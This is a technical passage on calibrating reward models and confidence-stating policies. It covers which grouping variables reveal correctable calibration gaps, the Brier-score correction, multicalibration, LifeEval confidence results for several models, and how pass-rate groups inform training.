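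The link between the number of distinct answers and the observed pass rate is partly arithmetic. If n solutions contain m distinct answers and only one answer is right, at most n − m + 1 of the solutions can be correct. For example, eight solutions with seven distinct answers include at most two correct ones. Agreement is less conclusive, because eight identical answers may all be right or all be wrong.

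### When a gap is a real fault

The number of distinct answers is closely tied to the outcomes, yet a gap between groups formed from it would be a real fault, while a gap between the common and rare organisms in *Bio-VQA* may not be one. A grouping variable should therefore be judged by whether someone could use it to place a solution in a group before checking the solution, rather than by whether it is independent of the outcomes.

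If so, the gap can be corrected by simple subtraction. Suppose a group has a signed gap g, and we subtract g from every score in it. The change in the group's Brier score is

E[(r − Z)²] − E[(r − g − Z)²] = 2g × E[r − Z] − g² = g².

Subtracting a group's gap g from each of its scores lowers the group's Brier score by g². If a corrected score falls below 0 or above 1, moving it to the nearest limit can lower the Brier score further and never raises it. But the correction requires knowing the group at the time of scoring.

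In the four-type example, half of the problems that score 0.3 have a pass rate of 0.1 and the other half have a pass rate of 0.5. Suppose a probe of the policy's activations flags 80% of the harder problems and 20% of the easier ones. The flagged problems have a mean pass rate of 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.18, and the others have a mean of 0.42.

| Problems scoring 0.3 | Success rate | Signed gap | Corrected score |
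|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged by the probe | 0.18 | +0.12 | 0.18 |
| Not flagged | 0.42 | −0.12 | 0.42 |
| Pass rate 0.1 | 0.10 | +0.20 | cannot be applied |
| Pass rate 0.5 | 0.50 | −0.20 | cannot be applied |

The score of 0.3 is calibrated, but it leaves out information that the probe supplies. Using the probe lowers the Brier score on these problems from 0.210 to 0.196 and shrinks the gap on the problems with a pass rate of 0.1 from +0.20 to +0.13. Removing the rest of the gap would require a better forecast, which may not exist.

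The next table applies the test to the grouping variables discussed so far.

| Grouping variable | Can someone know it before checking the solution? |
|---|---|
| Human level | Yes if the problem has a label; otherwise mostly, from its text |
| Topic or length of the problem | Yes |
| Which policy wrote the solution | Usually |
| Difficulty predicted from activations | Yes |
| Number of distinct answers | Yes, once the samples exist |
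| Rarity of the correct answer | No |
| Pass rate of other models or an earlier policy | Only for problems that someone has already run and marked |
| The policy's own pass rate | No |

When problems are grouped by a variable that can be known in advance, a calibration gap too large to be chance is a real fault that can be corrected. Otherwise, the gap may only show that nobody could have foreseen which problems would be hard.

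Some errors in a reward model's scores can be corrected even though they don't come from its training. When a reward model scores one solution at a time, its input doesn't show how many different answers the policy gave, but the user can count them and adjust the scores afterwards. Similarly, a PRM's input doesn't identify the policy that will continue a solution, but the developer normally knows which policy it is and can fit a separate correction for each one.

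### Calibration within every group of a chosen family

Computer scientists call the general requirement multicalibration, a term from a 2018 paper by Hébert-Johnson and co-authors. A score is multicalibrated for a family of groups if it is calibrated within each one:

E[Z | r, G] = r for every group G in the family and every score r that occurs in it.

The groups may overlap. If a family includes every MATH level, every topic and every policy, a hard geometry problem belongs to several groups at once. In practice, the definition allows a small error and ignores very small groups.

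Multiaccuracy requires a signed gap of zero in every group. It is weaker than multicalibration because overconfidence at some scores can cancel underconfidence at others within a group. Reports that give one signed gap per difficulty group test only multiaccuracy.

A developer can approach multicalibration by repeating the correction above, each time finding a group and score bin where the gap exceeds some tolerance and subtracting the gap from the scores there. A correction for one group can worsen calibration in an overlapping group, but the process still ends because every correction lowers the overall Brier score, which can't fall below zero. If each correction removes a gap of at least 0.1 from at least 2% of the data, it lowers the Brier score by at least 0.02 × 0.1² = 0.0002. Starting from a Brier score of 0.21, there can be at most 1,050 corrections.

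That argument holds only if the developer knows the true gaps, and a large family makes them hard to measure. Five difficulty levels, ten score bins and three policies make 150 combinations. With 1,024 labelled solutions, the number Agnihotri and Kapoor used for calibration, each combination would have about seven on average. The standard error of a success rate near 0.5 would be about 0.19. Many corrections would reflect noise, so the developer would need to check them on new problems.

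Whether multicalibration is a reasonable requirement also depends on the choice of group family. Suppose the family includes a group for every exact pass rate. Within the group with pass rate p, a problem-level score r adds no information about the outcome, so E[Z | r, p] = p. Multicalibration then requires the score to equal the pass rate, r = p, for every problem. A developer who treats every gap by pass rate as a fault is requiring the same thing.

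### Tests that set difficulty from outside

The calibration errors on *LifeEval*, a life-expectancy test by Michael and colleagues, clearly count as a real fault, because each question includes the margin of error allowed around the true age at death. With a margin of 1 year, the 11 models were overconfident, with an average signed gap of +0.246. With a margin of 20 years, which made the task easy, they were underconfident. Their average confidence was 80.5% and the chance of success was 92.0%, a gap of −0.115.

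Each question states its margin, so we can apply a separate correction for each margin. The formula for g² implies that this correction would lower the average Brier score by at least 0.060 at 1 year and 0.013 at 20 years.

The results for individual models also show that the average gap and the response to difficulty are distinct. The coefficient in the last column measures how much overconfidence rises with difficulty. A value of 0 means full adjustment to difficulty, and a value of about 1 means none.

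| Model | Mean confidence | Mean chance of success | Signed gap | Coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 3 | 0.798 | 0.530 | +0.268 | 0.996 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.636 | 0.538 | +0.098 | 0.192 |
| GPT-4o | 0.598 | 0.545 | +0.053 | 0.604 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.572 | 0.544 | +0.028 | 0.053 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.498 | 0.540 | −0.042 | 0.327 |

GPT-4o has a smaller average gap than Gemini 2.5 Flash, but its confidence changes much less with difficulty. If we extend each model's fitted line to questions where the best guess has a 10% chance of being right, GPT-4o's gap is about +0.34 and Gemini's is about +0.19. Where the best guess has a 90% chance, the gaps are about −0.15 for GPT-4o and +0.03 for Gemini. Lowering all of Gemini's confidences would remove most of its error, but doing the same for GPT-4o would make it even more underconfident on easy questions.

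A training reward can affect the average gap too. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* compares rewards for a policy that states its confidence, using datasets that include DeepMath-103K, a collection of mathematics problems. One reward gives c for a correct answer with confidence c and c + ln(1 − c) for a wrong one. When the true chance of success is 0.5, a policy loses 0.055 of expected reward by stating 0.7 and 0.032 by stating 0.3. In the experiments, rewards that penalize overconfidence more, as this one does, tended to produce less confident models than rewards that penalize underconfidence more.

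No such reward can supply missing information about difficulty, however. The expected reward for a given confidence is a straight line in the chance of success, so a policy that can't tell hard problems from easy ones does best to state their average pass rate. Even perfect training would leave the usual overconfidence on hard problems and underconfidence on easy ones. To interpret gaps on easy, medium and hard subsets of a dataset such as DeepMath-103K, an analyst should therefore separate a shift that all three share from differences between them. (As noted earlier, the paper's calibration bias has the opposite sign to the signed gap.)

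The paper also uses a version of HotpotQA, a set of questions with source texts, that removes two of the sources at random. Some questions lose a source they need and become harder. Because the removal is random, an analyst can compare the same questions with and without the necessary evidence. The policy isn't told whether a needed source is missing, but the remaining sources are in its input, so a policy that estimates its own accuracy well should be less confident when one is missing.

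#### What carries over to reward models

These studies measure a policy's confidence in its own answers, so their numbers do not describe reward models, which score another system's solutions. A reward model's gap can change when the policy changes, even if the problems stay the same. Reasoning models did well on *LifeEval*, so it is plausible that a reward model that reasons before scoring would adjust better to difficulty, but *LifeEval* didn't test that.

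The design of *LifeEval* carries over more directly. For problems with numerical answers, a developer could keep the same solutions, vary how much error the checker allows, and tell the reward model the tolerance. A stricter tolerance can only turn passes into failures, so a good reward model's average score should fall along with the success rate. For code, the developer could vary the time limit. Since the reward model receives the tolerance or time limit, any calibration gap that depends on it is a correctable fault.

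### What pass-rate groups are still good for

Pass-rate groups remain useful for studying training. Many training methods compare several answers to the same problem, and if a checker marks them all right or all wrong, the policy learns nothing from the comparison. The chance that eight answers include both is

1 − p⁸ − (1 − p)⁸.

The probability that eight independent samples include both a success and a failure is 0.99 at a pass rate of 0.5, 0.57 at 0.1 and 0.08 at 0.01. Human difficulty labels are much worse than pass rates at identifying the useful problems. Lugoloobi and colleagues warn that as reasoning improves, human labels may increasingly misrepresent what models find hard, which would affect uses such as choosing training data.

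When a reward model replaces the checker, the policy also changes on problems where all eight answers are wrong, because their scores usually differ and training favours the highest-scoring one. Pass-rate groups are a good way to find these problems, but the signed gap is the wrong thing to measure on them because it doesn't show how much the scores differ. If every answer scores 0.3, the gap is +0.3 and the policy learns nothing from the comparison. If seven score 0 and one scores 0.8, the gap is only +0.1, but training strongly rewards the answer that scored 0.8.

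Pass-rate groups can also show where a reward model helps and where it does harm. Li and colleagues divided the 500 MATH problems into five groups by the policy's pass rate over ten samples. They then drew 32 solutions per problem and compared picking the answer the reward model scored highest with taking a majority vote. The majority vote did better on easy problems and the reward model did better on hard ones.

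The grouping makes that direction likely for any imperfect reward model. On a problem with a pass rate of 0.9, the majority among 32 answers is almost certain to be right, so the reward model has almost no room to improve on it and can easily do worse. On a problem with a pass rate of 0.05, the majority is usually wrong, so the reward model has room to improve on it. The harm on easy problems is still real, but a developer can avoid some of it without knowing any pass rate by accepting the majority answer when the samples largely agree.
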